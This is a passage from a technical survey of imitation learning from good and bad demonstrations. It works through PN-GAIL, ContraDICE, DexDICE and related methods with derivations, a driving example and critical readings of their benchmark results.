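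Whether this is a fault depends on what the score means. If 0.2 is the probability that a case came from the good driver, then he is expected to have made one of the five decisions to drive on, and 0.8 of a decision to brake. He therefore drives on slightly more often than he brakes, and 2IWIL copies him correctly. But if 0.2 is a rating of how good the action is, five poor actions don't add up to a good one, and 2IWIL's weights are wrong. People asked for "confidence" may well give ratings rather than probabilities.

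PN-GAIL's objective keeps the positive part and adds the remainder of each score on the learner's side:

$$\min_\pi\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log D]+\mathbb{E}_M[c\log(1-D)]+\mathbb{E}_M[(1-c)\log D].$$

A pair with a confidence of 0.2 counts as 0.2 of a good example and 0.8 of a bad one. For a fixed policy, setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero at each pair gives

$$\frac{\rho_\pi+(1-c)\rho_M}{D}=\frac{c\,\rho_M}{1-D},\qquad\text{so}\qquad D^*=\frac{\rho_\pi+(1-c)\rho_M}{\rho_\pi+\rho_M}.$$

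This is the first half of the paper's main theorem. However often a pair appears in the recordings, its reward $-\log D^*$ can't exceed $-\log(1-c)$, which is 0.22 for a confidence $c$ of 0.2 and 1.61 for a confidence of 0.8.

For a learner that chooses at random at the amber light, the rewards are as follows (calculated here).

| Method | Drive on | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| 2IWIL | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| PN-GAIL | 0.13 | 0.22 |

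The ranking is reversed. If training continues until both actions earn the same reward, the 2IWIL learner drives on 56% of the time and the PN-GAIL learner 28%.

### Where PN-GAIL settles

The second half of the theorem says that, with a perfect discriminator, the policy minimises

$$2\,\mathrm{JS}(\rho_\pi,\rho_M)-\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_1)-(1-p)\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_B\,\|\,\rho_1)$$

plus a constant, where $\rho_1$ is the learner's data and the bad data combined, $(\rho_\pi+(1-p)\rho_B)/(2-p)$. Liu and colleagues read this as moving towards the recordings as a whole while moving away from the bad part, so that the learner imitates only the optimal demonstrations. The formula doesn't show where those forces balance, but a direct calculation does.

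Assume that the scores are true probabilities. Then $c\rho_M=p\rho_G$ and $(1-c)\rho_M=(1-p)\rho_B$, so the discriminator separates $\rho_\pi+(1-p)\rho_B$ from $p\rho_G$. The first has a total mass of $2-p$ and the second a total mass of $p$. The learner does best when the discriminator can't separate them at all, which means that one is a constant multiple of the other:

$$\rho_\pi+(1-p)\rho_B=(2-p)\rho_G.$$

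The fixed point is therefore

$$\rho_\pi=(2-p)\,\rho_G-(1-p)\,\rho_B$$

wherever this is non-negative (derived here). The learner starts from the good demonstrator and moves further along the line that leads away from the bad one. So PN-GAIL doesn't imitate only the good data, as the paper concludes, but overshoots it. It has the same fixed point as the method of Zhu and colleagues, which also puts failures in the learner's class, with a repulsion weight of $\alpha=1-p$.

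Three properties make this a safer kind of repulsion than subtracting a divergence.

- The objective stays convex in $\rho_\pi$, as it does in Zhu and colleagues' method.
- The environment's dynamics don't get in the way. The Bellman flow equations are linear, and the coefficients $2-p$ and $-(1-p)$ sum to 1, so if both drivers satisfy the equations from the same starting states, the fixed point does too. Only a negative value can make it unattainable.
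- Behaviour that both drivers show equally often stays as it is, because $(2-p)-(1-p)=1$.

The next table gives the fixed points for one careful driver at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and one reckless driver at (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). Each entry lists the values for braking early, changing lanes and closing up, in that order.

| Share of good data, $p$ | GAIL and UID | 2IWIL | PN-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.55, 0.30, 0.15 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.65, 0.30, 0.05 |
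| 0.8 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.30, 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.35, 0.30, 0.35 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.20, 0 |

When $p$ is below 0.8, the formula would give closing up a negative probability, so the learner never closes up. Lane changes also become less common as $p$ falls, but they never drop below 17%. Subtracting KL divergences almost eliminated lane changes. If the two drivers have no state-action pair in common, the best policy is the careful driver's.

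The mix of data sets the strength of the repulsion, which is $1-p$. Adding more recordings of reckless driving therefore makes the learner overshoot further, even if they contain nothing new. A designer could control the strength directly by multiplying the third term of the objective by a chosen factor. The discriminator's output settles at $1-p/2$ instead of one half. With 20% good data, a successful run ends with $D$ at 0.9 everywhere, which someone used to GAIL might mistake for failure.

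### Six tasks and two ablations

Liu and colleagues compared PN-GAIL with GAIL, 2IWIL, IC-GAIL and WGAIL on six simulated control tasks, using five random seeds. They reused the 2IWIL demonstrations and scores for five of the tasks. For the sixth, Pendulum, they mixed data from an optimal policy and a half-trained one in a 1:4 ratio. They labelled 20% of the pairs on each task. PN-GAIL had the highest return on all six tasks. The gap was clearest on Pendulum, where they describe its policy as near-optimal and the others as failures.

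Pendulum is also the task where the scores were ratings. The researchers used normalised rewards as confidences, so 2IWIL's weights no longer had the meaning that its derivation requires. The result supports PN-GAIL for data with ratings, but it isn't evidence that 2IWIL mishandles true probabilities. "Near-optimal" is also generous. In a separate table in the paper, PN-GAIL's average return on Pendulum is −466 (standard deviation 133), about two-thirds of the way from a random policy's −1201 to the optimal policy's −117. The next best method scored −582 (standard deviation 185).

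PN-GAIL changes both the objective and the score classifier of 2IWIL, so the ablations removed one change at a time. In the loss for 2IWIL's classifier, when 20% of the pairs are labelled, any labelled pair with a confidence above 0.2 gets a negative coefficient on one term. The classifier can then lower the loss by scoring that pair ever higher, and it ends up scoring the unlabelled pairs too low. Liu and colleagues added a balancing term, which reduced the average error in the scores from 0.213 to 0.056 on Ant and from 0.132 to 0.014 on Walker2d, a two-legged walker. The reduction was smaller on Pendulum, from 0.126 to 0.097.

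The full method did better than either partial version on every task, so both changes contributed. Part of PN-GAIL's lead over the original 2IWIL therefore comes from better scores rather than from repulsion.

Other tests varied the data:

- With good and half-trained data in the ratio 1 to 10 on Ant, the methods in the main comparison all ended close to GAIL, and only PN-GAIL learned something useful. The scores here were normalised rewards again.
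- On Pendulum, performance rose with the share of good data, from 10% to 20% to 40%.
- Labelling only 1% of the pairs on Ant lowered performance slightly. The whole dataset has 600 pairs, so this means about six labels.
- Noise in the scores, with a standard deviation of up to 0.4, still left satisfactory performance on Pendulum.
- Removing up to 60% of the bad demonstrations on Ant made no significant difference.

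The last result is the most relevant to the value of negative data. Liu and colleagues suggest that the good demonstrations were already enough to learn an optimal policy, so the extra bad ones added no useful information.

### Ignoring a driver and avoiding him

A weight of zero is right for a driver whose recordings carry no information, such as one whose sensors were broken. A negative weight is useful when the bad driver's recordings help to clean up the good driver's. Suppose the careful driver has bad days, so that 10% of his recorded pairs are reckless, while 10% of the reckless driver's are careful. In the three-pair example, the recordings then show (0.55, 0.30, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.30, 0.55). Giving the reckless driver a weight of zero leaves the car closing up 15% of the time. The combination

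$$1.125\,\rho_1-0.125\,\rho_2$$

gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which is purely careful driving. This has the same form as PN-GAIL's fixed point. More generally, if a share $e$ of the good source is bad and a share $g$ of the bad source is good, the right repulsion weight is $\alpha=e/(1-e-g)$ (derived here). It is zero when the good source is already pure. At $\alpha=0.5$ the car in the example would stop closing up entirely, so even a useful negative weight can easily be four times too large.

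*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) estimates such shares from the data. It models each demonstrator as a different mixture of the same good and bad behaviour. A classifier learns to predict which demonstrator produced each pair. Its predictions and the current estimates of the shares together give the probability that the pair is good. Those probabilities are then used to update the shares, and the two steps alternate. In one test, only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's pairs were good, but the learned policy was still comparable to one trained on the good pairs alone.

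LEOS-IL still needs some labels. If we swap the labels "good" and "bad" and change each share $e$ to $1-e$, the recordings look exactly the same. We can therefore use unlabelled recordings to find that there are two kinds of driving, but an expert has to judge at least one pair to determine which kind to copy. The sign of a weight has to come from a person, or from an assumption such as WGAIL's that good behaviour is more common.

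Weights can apply to parts of a demonstration instead of whole drivers. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026) weights each subtask's contribution to a cloning loss by the subtask's correctness. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) derives its weights from a model that learns from moments where a robot retries a step, and uses them to suppress the short stretches that contain mistakes. Finer weights reduce the harm that a single label does to the correct parts of a bad recording. Both methods suppress mistakes without pushing the policy away from them. This is probably wise in a cloning loss, because a $-\log\pi$ term with a negative weight has no lower limit.

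### The price of a wrong sign

Labelling a good driver as bad does more harm than ignoring him. Of the two good drivers from the start of this section, the first prefers braking early and the second prefers changing lanes. If someone mislabels the second as bad, a learner using KL divergences and a repulsion weight of 0.5 behaves as follows (derived here).

| Second good driver's weight | Brake early | Change lanes | Close up |
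|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.105 |
| 0 (ignored) | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| −0.5 (mislabelled) | 0.828 | 0.103 | 0.069 |

Ignoring the second driver leaves the car changing lanes as often as the first driver. Mislabelling him cuts lane changes to a third of that, because they are what distinguish him from the first driver. The car then avoids a safe driver's personal style but gains little safety. Both drivers close up equally often, so comparing them gives the car no information about closing up.

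A mislabelled driver who behaves exactly like the correctly labelled one does no harm in theory, because the formula then returns $\rho_G$ at every $\alpha$ below 1. In practice the two sets of recordings differ by chance, and the exponent $1/(1-\alpha)$ magnifies those differences. The damage depends on how unusual the driver is, and a careless labeller is probably more likely to mark unusual drivers as bad. A designer who is unsure about a driver risks losing good behaviour by choosing a negative weight, whereas a weight of zero only loses some data.

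### What flawed drivers reveal together

These weighting schemes all blend the demonstrators' behaviour. Kim and colleagues instead keep each demonstrator as a separate constraint on the reward. Someone sets a limit $\varepsilon_i$ on how far each demonstrator $i$ falls short of the best possible policy, and the method keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator is within their limit. The constraints are linear, so a standard linear programme can handle them in a small environment.

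Adding a demonstrator can only shrink this set of rewards, if the declared limits are true. The set can shrink to the rewards that make the ideal policy optimal even if no demonstrator is close to ideal. This requires every seriously wrong reward to conflict with the limit of some demonstrator who is nearly as bad as that limit allows. A loose limit such as "no more than terrible" rules out almost no rewards.

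The experiment used a 20 by 20 grid with 20 shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew one shortcut and ignored the rest, so none of them was good overall. The table shows how far the ideal policy falls short of optimal under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps, where zero is perfect.

| Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning | 0.564 | 0.550 |
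| Feasible reward set | 0.389 | 0.043 |

The maximum entropy method fits the demonstrators' combined behaviour, and only one of the twenty uses any given shortcut, so more data hardly helps. Intersecting the demonstrators' constraints makes use of the one thing each of them knows.

In a test with a small language model, each of five demonstrators could use one arithmetic tool correctly and made wrong calls to the others. The learned model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum entropy version averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

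These demonstrators have the right aims but are incompetent in places, and the method depends on this. For a reckless driver, there is no useful upper limit on how badly he performs. It is more natural to set a lower limit, saying that he falls short by at least some amount. But the linear programme can't include a lower limit, because the set of rewards that satisfy it isn't convex (derived here).

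There is another place for him, however. Many rewards usually remain after all the constraints, including a constant one that treats all behaviour alike. Kim and colleagues choose among them by maximising the difference in return between the average demonstrator and a baseline policy known to be much worse. When they fine-tune a language model, the pretrained model is the baseline, and they suggest a uniform policy where no natural baseline exists. A recorded bad demonstrator could serve instead (a suggestion made here), and the selection would become

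$$\max_r\ \sum_x r(x)\big[\bar\rho(x)-\rho_B(x)\big],$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average of the competent demonstrators and $r$ ranges over the rewards that remain. He would then have a full weight of −1 against their total of 1, the point at which the KL objective loses its curvature. Here that causes no runaway, since the rewards are non-negative and sum to 1. The constraints would also limit the damage from a wrong label, because a mislabelled driver could change which of the remaining rewards the method selects but could never bring back one that the other drivers had ruled out.

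## Learning from recorded good and bad demonstrations

A car that learns by trial and error has to tailgate to learn that tailgating earns a low reward. GAIL has this drawback whether or not it also learns from bad demonstrations. Ho and Ermon's runs on Hopper used 25 million state-action pairs, which at ten per second would be almost 700 hours of driving, much of it bad. Offline training uses only recordings, so nobody has to let a half-trained car onto the road or use a half-trained treatment policy in a hospital. Seo and colleagues also give more ordinary reasons for training offline, such as wear on a robot, limited access to it and slow resets between attempts.

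GAIL cannot train on recordings alone. *OLLIE* (2024) classifies GAIL as a method that needs continual interaction with the environment. One of the two steps that need this interaction is training the discriminator, which compares the learner's state-action pairs with the demonstrator's. A fixed set of recordings contains no pairs from the learner. If a designer substitutes other drivers' recordings, the discriminator learns to tell those drivers from the good driver and does not adapt as the learner improves.

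The policy update is the other difficulty. Reinforcement learning estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action $a$ in state $s$. If the estimate for an untried action is too high, an online learner tries the action, earns less than expected and corrects the estimate. An offline learner never tries it, so the error remains and leads the policy to favour that action. In *D4RL*, a standard collection of recorded datasets, Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) note that the value estimates of ordinary algorithms can diverge during training on an expert's recordings.

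### Three sets of recordings

ContraDICE, the algorithm of Hoang and colleagues, minimises the difference of KL divergences introduced earlier, with $\alpha$ below 1 so that the objective is convex. It takes a small set of good demonstrations, a small set of bad ones and a much larger unlabelled set. The good and unlabelled recordings together form the union set, with occupancy measure $\rho_U$. Measuring everything relative to $\rho_U$ turns the objective into

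$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_U)-\mathbb{E}_\rho[\Psi],\qquad \Psi=\log\frac{\rho_G}{\rho_U}-\alpha\log\frac{\rho_B}{\rho_U}.$$

The first term keeps the learner near recorded behaviour. The correction term $\Psi$ is high for pairs that are common in the good data and rare in the bad data.

Two classifiers estimate the ratios in $\Psi$ before the policy starts training. One learns the probability $c$ that a pair came from the good set and not the union set, and $c/(1-c)$ then equals $\rho_G/\rho_U$. The other does the same for the bad set. Neither needs the learner's own behaviour, so both can stay fixed. (The printed pseudocode gives the classifiers the next state instead of the state-action pair, so the implementation seems to compare where actions lead.)

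In the three-pair example, suppose that 20% of the unlabelled recordings come from the careful driver and 80% from the reckless one. Their proportions of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) combine to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) for the union. Braking early is three times as common in the good data as in the union and half as common in the bad data, so $\Psi=\log 3+\alpha\log 2$.

### From occupancy measures to values

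The learner still needs an occupancy measure that obeys the Bellman flow equations. Hoang and colleagues attach a multiplier $Q(s,a)$ to each equation. For fixed multipliers, the best occupancy measure is $\rho_U$ times an exponential, and substituting it gives the dual problem

$$\max_\pi\min_Q\ (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s_0,a_0)]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_U\left[\exp\left(\frac{\Psi+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s',a')]-Q(s,a)}{1-\alpha}\right)\right].$$

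Here $s_0$ is a starting state and $s'$ is the next state. The policy chooses the actions $a_0$ and $a'$, but they don't have to be carried out because all the states come from recordings. *Dual RL* (2023), which introduced an earlier offline method called ReCOIL, also uses the dual problem to avoid needing samples from the learner's occupancy measure, which estimating the divergence directly would require.

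ContraDICE then adds an entropy term with weight $\lambda$ ($\beta$ in the paper). This term measures the policy's KL divergence from $\mu_U$, the average policy in the recordings, so it pulls the learner towards recorded actions instead of random ones. Let $V(s)$ be the average of $Q$ over the policy's actions minus this penalty. The quantity $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$ is then the reward that the values imply for a step.

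The exponential makes training difficult. At $\alpha=0.8$, lowering $Q$ by 2 for one pair multiplies that pair's term by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. When Hoang and colleagues kept the exponent between −7 and 7, the numerical failures stopped, but scores fell and the method learned almost nothing on some tasks.

### A linear bound and a quadratic penalty

Their remedy uses the inequality $e^t\ge 1+t$. Splitting the exponential into a part with $\Psi$ and a part with $Q$, and replacing the second part by its linear bound, gives (up to a constant)

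$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)]-\mathbb{E}_U\big[\delta(s,a)\,\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')\big)\big],\qquad \delta=\exp\left(\frac{\Psi}{1-\alpha}\right).$$

The objective is linear in $Q$ for a fixed policy and concave in the policy for a fixed $Q$, so the maximum and minimum can be swapped. The best policy for a given $Q$ is $\pi(a|s)\propto\mu_U(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$. Substituting it into the objective leaves a convex minimisation over $Q$, so training no longer alternates between the policy and an opponent, as it does in GAIL.

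This objective is convex but has no minimum. Adding a constant $k$ to every $Q$ changes it by $(1-\gamma)\,k\,(1-\mathbb{E}_U[\delta])$. With exact ratios, the average of $\delta$ is 1 at $\alpha=0$ and above 1 at every positive $\alpha$, unless the two demonstrators behave identically. In the driving example the average is 3.9 at $\alpha=0.5$, so the optimiser could lower the objective without limit by raising all the $Q$ values together (derived here).

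Hoang and colleagues add the penalty $\tfrac12(Q-\gamma V(s'))^2$ and describe it as a way to enhance stability. It does more than that. With $V$ held fixed, setting the derivative with respect to $Q$ to zero gives

$$Q(s,a)=\delta(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

This is the standard value update of reinforcement learning with $\delta$ as a fixed reward (derived here). The working algorithm therefore amounts to offline reinforcement learning, in which the two classifiers set the reward of every recorded pair in advance. That reward is never negative, so the car is not penalized for a pair typical of the bad demonstrator. It receives almost no reward for that pair and misses what it could have earned by driving carefully.

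Each round of training has three updates:

1. Move $Q$ towards $\delta+\gamma V(s')$ on a batch from the union set.
2. Fit $V$ by minimising the average of $e^t-t-1$, where $t=(Q-V)/\lambda$. The best fit is $\lambda\log\mathbb{E}[e^{Q/\lambda}]$ over recorded actions, a soft version of the maximum.
3. Train the policy by behavioural cloning on the union set, with weight $e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$ on each pair.

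The second update comes from XQL and never evaluates an unrecorded action, so it avoids the values that offline data cannot correct. But it also brings an exponential back into training, and *Dual RL* shows XQL diverging because of it. A large $\lambda$ keeps the exponent small.

The third update, Q-weighted cloning, uses the weight $e^{Q/\lambda}$ instead of the more usual $e^{(Q-V)/\lambda}$. In theory both give the same policy, because $V(s)$ rescales the weights of all actions in a state equally. In practice the usual weight oscillated and was often too high on bad transitions, which Hoang and colleagues attribute to errors in $V$. The new weight may also help because it is $e^{V(s)/\lambda}$ times the usual one, so more of the policy network's capacity goes to states with high $V(s)$ and less to states that only a poor driver reaches (derived here).

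### What happens as α approaches 1

The linear bound takes $Q$ out of the exponent but leaves $\Psi/(1-\alpha)$ there. The table shows the reward $\delta$ in the driving example.

| $\alpha$ | $1/(1-\alpha)$ | Brake early | Change lanes | Close up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 4.7 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 44 | 1 | 0.014 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 3,888 | 1 | 0.00015 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 million | 1 | 0.00000002 |

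At $\alpha=0.9$, one kind of behaviour receives nearly all the reward, which is another form of the collapse described earlier. The same exponent also magnifies classifier errors. Overestimating $\rho_G/\rho_U$ by 20% inflates the reward by a factor of 1.6 at $\alpha=0.6$ and 6.2 at $\alpha=0.9$. Larger errors are likely when the good set is a single trajectory that the classifier can memorise. If the classifier gives a memorised pair a probability of 0.99, the ratio is 99, which alone contributes a factor of about 97,500 to the reward at $\alpha=0.6$.

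Lane changes keep a reward of 1 at every $\alpha$. More generally, if both demonstrators visit a pair $r$ times as often as the union does, its reward is $r$ at every $\alpha$ (derived here). This partly answers Islam's objection that uniform repulsion discards the correct parts of a failed trajectory. Stopping for pedestrians would keep its reward here, whereas two GAIL discriminators would halve it at $\alpha=0.5$. However, as $\alpha$ increases, that reward would still shrink relative to the rewards for the careful driver's distinctive habits.

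### Eighteen mixtures of data

Hoang and colleagues tested ContraDICE on nine simulated tasks from D4RL, with two kinds of unlabelled data for each. Four tasks involve walking or running robots, four involve a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom, and one involves a robot arm operating kitchen appliances. The good set was always one expert trajectory. The bad set had 10 trajectories on the locomotion tasks and 25 on the others. Each unlabelled set combined a complete dataset of poorer behaviour with 30 expert trajectories for locomotion, 100 for the hand and one for the kitchen.

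The bad trajectories came from the same poorer dataset, so the learner already had them without labels. Comparing ContraDICE with and without bad data therefore tests the value of the labels, not of extra recordings. The next table gives average scores over all 18 combinations with five training seeds each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a reference expert 100.

| Method | Recordings used | Average score |
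|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Good | 2.9 |
| Cloning | Unlabelled | 26.4 |
| SMODICE | Good, unlabelled | 21.2 |
| ILID | Good, unlabelled | 32.4 |
| ReCOIL | Good, unlabelled | 56.6 |
| ContraDICE, $\alpha=0$ | Good, unlabelled | 78.8 |
| SafeDICE | Bad, unlabelled | 19.5 |
| DWBC-GB | All three | 9.2 |
| ContraDICE | All three | 94.1 |

Adding the bad labels raised ContraDICE's score on all 18 combinations, but five of them account for two-thirds of the total improvement. The other 13 gained about 7 points on average. The next table lists those five combinations and the one with the smallest gain, with standard deviations for ContraDICE.

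| Task, unlabelled data | ContraDICE, $\alpha=0$ | ContraDICE | ReCOIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relocate a ball, cloned | 34.5 ± 13.9 | 92.1 ± 11.1 | 1.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 70.6 ± 17.9 | 103.7 ± 16.3 | 46.1 |
| Twirl a pen, cloned | 66.3 ± 21.5 | 96.4 ± 19.4 | 79.2 |
| Cheetah, medium | 48.6 ± 4.4 | 77.6 ± 8.1 | 42.5 |
| Kitchen, mixed | 20.3 ± 14.1 | 48.9 ± 16.4 | 50.6 |
| Open a door, human | 104.7 ± 1.5 | 105.0 ± 1.2 | 100.3 |

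The mixed Kitchen data were the only case in which ReCOIL scored higher than ContraDICE, and the difference is well within the noise.

ReCOIL's low average is uncertain. *Dual RL* reports an average of 81.6 for it on what appear to be the same eight locomotion mixtures, compared with 53.8 in the rerun. On Cheetah with random data, the two figures are 76.9 and 2.0. Simple cloning scores about the same in both papers on these mixtures, so a difference in the data probably isn't the cause. If the higher figures are right, ReCOIL is close to ContraDICE without bad data (85.4 on the same eight) and still behind ContraDICE with it (99.7). The two papers' hand-task results can't be compared this way, because cloning the human pen mixture scores 91 in one paper and 18 in the other.

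SafeDICE never received the good trajectory, so its score is weak evidence of how well it uses bad data. ILID keeps only transitions that connect to good behaviour, and with enough expert trajectories it overtook ContraDICE without bad data on the locomotion tasks. Hoang and colleagues attribute this to their cloning step, which uses the whole union set and may give some poor transitions a high weight.

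### The weighted-cloning baseline

DWBC-GB had the lowest average of the three methods that used bad data, although it received the same three datasets as ContraDICE. Hoang and colleagues built it from discriminator-weighted behavioural cloning (DWBC), which clones unlabelled pairs, giving more weight to those that look like expert behaviour. They added a second discriminator for bad behaviour and replaced the original output with the difference $c=c_G-c_B$. They take its failure as a sign that naively adapting a method to bad data can harm learning.

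The formulas suggest a narrower conclusion, that the method still imitates the bad demonstrator at half strength. An unlabelled pair gets the weight $1/(1-c)$, which made sense when $c$ was a probability. Here $c$ is a difference that runs from −1 to 1, so a certainly bad pair still gets a weight of ½, compared with 1 for an uninformative pair. On tasks such as Cheetah, nearly all the unlabelled data come from the bad demonstrator.

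The weight on good pairs has a worse fault. It contains the term $-\eta/\big(c(1-c)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a positive constant. When the two discriminators give a good pair almost equal scores, $c$ is near zero and the term is very large in magnitude. If $c_G$ is slightly higher, the term is negative and pushes the policy away from the good demonstration (derived here). This may be why DWBC-GB scored 5.6 on Cheetah with medium data, where cloning all the unlabelled data scored 42.5.

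Another problem, inherited from DWBC, is that the discriminators take the policy's own $\log\pi(a|s)$ as an input. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023) points out that such a discriminator isn't guaranteed to estimate the state-action distribution, so it is unclear what the difference between two such discriminators' outputs measures. A version whose weights fell to zero for bad pairs would have been a better test of whether weighted cloning can use negative data.

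### How many bad trajectories, and how much weight

With one good trajectory, ContraDICE did well even when it had a single bad one, and ten bad ones were enough for its best performance on every locomotion and hand task. Without bad data, it needed three to five good trajectories to reach its peak. Hoang and colleagues estimate that two to five bad trajectories help about as much as one good one. This estimate comes from tasks with thousands of unlabelled examples of both good and bad behaviour, and it may not apply elsewhere.

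They set $\alpha$ separately for each combination. They used 0.4 or 0.6 for 14 of the 18, and the full range was 0.2 (hammering, cloned data) to 0.8 (relocating a ball, human data). In a sweep from 0 to 0.9, performance was good over a broad range. They also tried values of 1 and above, after replacing $\exp(\Psi/(1-\alpha))$ with $\exp(\Psi)$ to avoid dividing by zero or a negative number. Results were good on some tasks but poor overall.

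The comparison with $\alpha=0$ changes two things at once. The reward can be written as

$$\delta=\left(\frac{\rho_G}{\rho_U}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\left(\frac{\rho_U}{\rho_B}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}},$$

and the first factor grows sharper with $\alpha$ without any bad data. In the driving example, braking early earns 15 times as much as closing up at $\alpha=0$. At $\alpha=0.6$ the first factor alone raises this to about 870 times, and the bad data bring it to about 3,240 (derived here). Some of the 15-point improvement may therefore come from a sharper preference for expert-like behaviour. The effect of adding more bad trajectories suggests that the labels matter too, because extra trajectories leave the first factor unchanged. A version with the first factor and not the second would separate the two effects.

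The entropy weight $\lambda$ matters at least as much. Hoang and colleagues describe performance as consistent over a wide range, but their own figures with random unlabelled data show sudden changes:

| $\lambda$ | Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 7.9 | 32.5 |
| 15 | 83.2 | 20.4 | 105.7 |
| 20 | 85.8 | 67.4 | 106.2 |
| 30 | 84.3 | 94.4 | 107.5 |

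A researcher with a simulator can find a good $\lambda$ by running each trained policy, but someone who chose offline training because trial runs are dangerous can't. The alternative is to estimate a policy's performance from recordings alone, which Fu and colleagues describe as not yet reliable enough when they built their benchmark in 2020. If the researchers also chose $\alpha$ by simulated score, the version with bad data had one more setting to tune than the version without, which would help explain why it did better on every combination.

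### What counted as bad

None of the bad demonstrators was a skilled agent with the wrong aim. Fu and colleagues made the "random" data with an untrained policy and the "medium" data by stopping training early. For each hand task, the "human" data consist of 25 demonstrations by people, all of which were labelled as bad. *Double Check Your State Before Trusting It* (2022) describes the "cloned" data as half human demonstrations and half recordings of a policy that imitates them but fails at the tasks.

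Some of the labels are therefore questionable even by the standard of the task. A person who opens the door more slowly than a trained program isn't showing behaviour to avoid. In the kitchen task, according to *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the "partial" data include complete solutions, so some of the 25 "bad" trajectories may have been successes. The "mixed" data contain no complete solution. ContraDICE still improved slightly on the human and partial data, so the questionable labels did no visible harm there. Hoang and colleagues assume correct labels and list noisy ones as future work.

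A harder case is a reckless driver who handles the car well and shares most of the careful driver's behaviour. The medium data come closest to this case, since a half-trained robot already does part of the task properly. Labelling the bad demonstrations added an average of 19 points on the four medium mixtures and 10 on the four random ones. This is mildly encouraging, although the medium mixtures also left more room for improvement. The scores measure only success at the task, so a policy could score 100 and still share a harmful habit with the bad demonstrator if the habit didn't lower its reward.

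### Later offline methods

An ICML conference page lists *DualCOIL* with an almost identical abstract. It is evidently the same work under a new name, so it doesn't count as a replication. Other recent work uses recorded bad behaviour without subtracting a divergence. For example, *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) trains a cost model that estimates how likely behaviour is to be unwanted, then learns a policy that keeps this cost low.

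DexDICE is also an offline method, and it restricts the learner to state-action pairs that a safe demonstrator visits. Like ContraDICE, it trains classifiers against a large unlabelled set, but it uses one of them as a filter. Seo and colleagues set the threshold so that the filter rejects about 1% of the safe demonstrator's pairs. They tested the method on 38 simulated tasks, with ten safe and ten high-performing trajectories for each, and it stayed within the safety limit on 31.

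The method was also tested on a real wheeled robot that had to reach a goal past two obstacles. One operator recorded ten fast and possibly unsafe runs, ten slow and careful runs, and 94 other runs. Each method had ten trials.

| Method | Reached the goal | Average time | Time spent too close to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the careful runs | 8 | 36.0 s | 3.8% |
| Matching both kinds of run | 8 | 15.9 s | 0.7% |
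| DexDICE | 10 | 16.9 s | 0% |

The fast runs come from a competent person who takes risks, so they resemble reckless driving more closely than runs from random or half-trained policies do. But DexDICE imitates the fast operator wherever the careful one has been, so the experiment supports limiting what the learner copies rather than pushing it away from a demonstrator. The proof that the learner never enters unsafe regions applies only to an ideal policy. The trained policy gives every action some probability, including those outside the safe demonstrator's range. Seo and colleagues reduce this risk by moving each proposed action back into that range before the robot carries it out, though in some states there may be no such action.

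## Learning when no good demonstrator is available

ContraDICE and DexDICE both need someone to pick out good recordings, but sometimes people have labelled only the bad ones. *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of black-box data from crashed cars and toxic chatbot replies reported by users.

Bad recordings alone don't determine a useful policy. If the three-pair example also includes stopping in the fast lane, which the reckless driver never does, a car that always stops there has an infinite KL divergence from him and the maximum JS divergence of $\log2\approx0.69$. A car that never leaves the garage has the same divergences. The careful driver's JS divergence from the reckless driver is only 0.20, because the two share so much behaviour, so pure avoidance ranks both stationary cars above the careful driver (calculated here).

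An entropy bonus doesn't help, since it spreads the learner over the options without ranking them. Jang and colleagues also consider rewarding KL divergence from the bad demonstrator while penalising divergence from a large unlabelled set, but reject this because the divergence from the bad demonstrator can still go to infinity. The learner needs another source of information about which behaviour is good, such as a task reward or the good behaviour somewhere in the unlabelled recordings.

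### A task reward

Venuto, Boussioux and colleagues (2019), in *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a designer can write a reward for the task but not for its dangers. Their learner maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_B),$$

where the occupancy measures cover states only. (They write $\beta$ for $\alpha$.) The method therefore doesn't need to know the demonstrator's actions, so video of bad driving could be enough. A parked car no longer wins, provided $\alpha$ is small enough, because it never earns the task reward.

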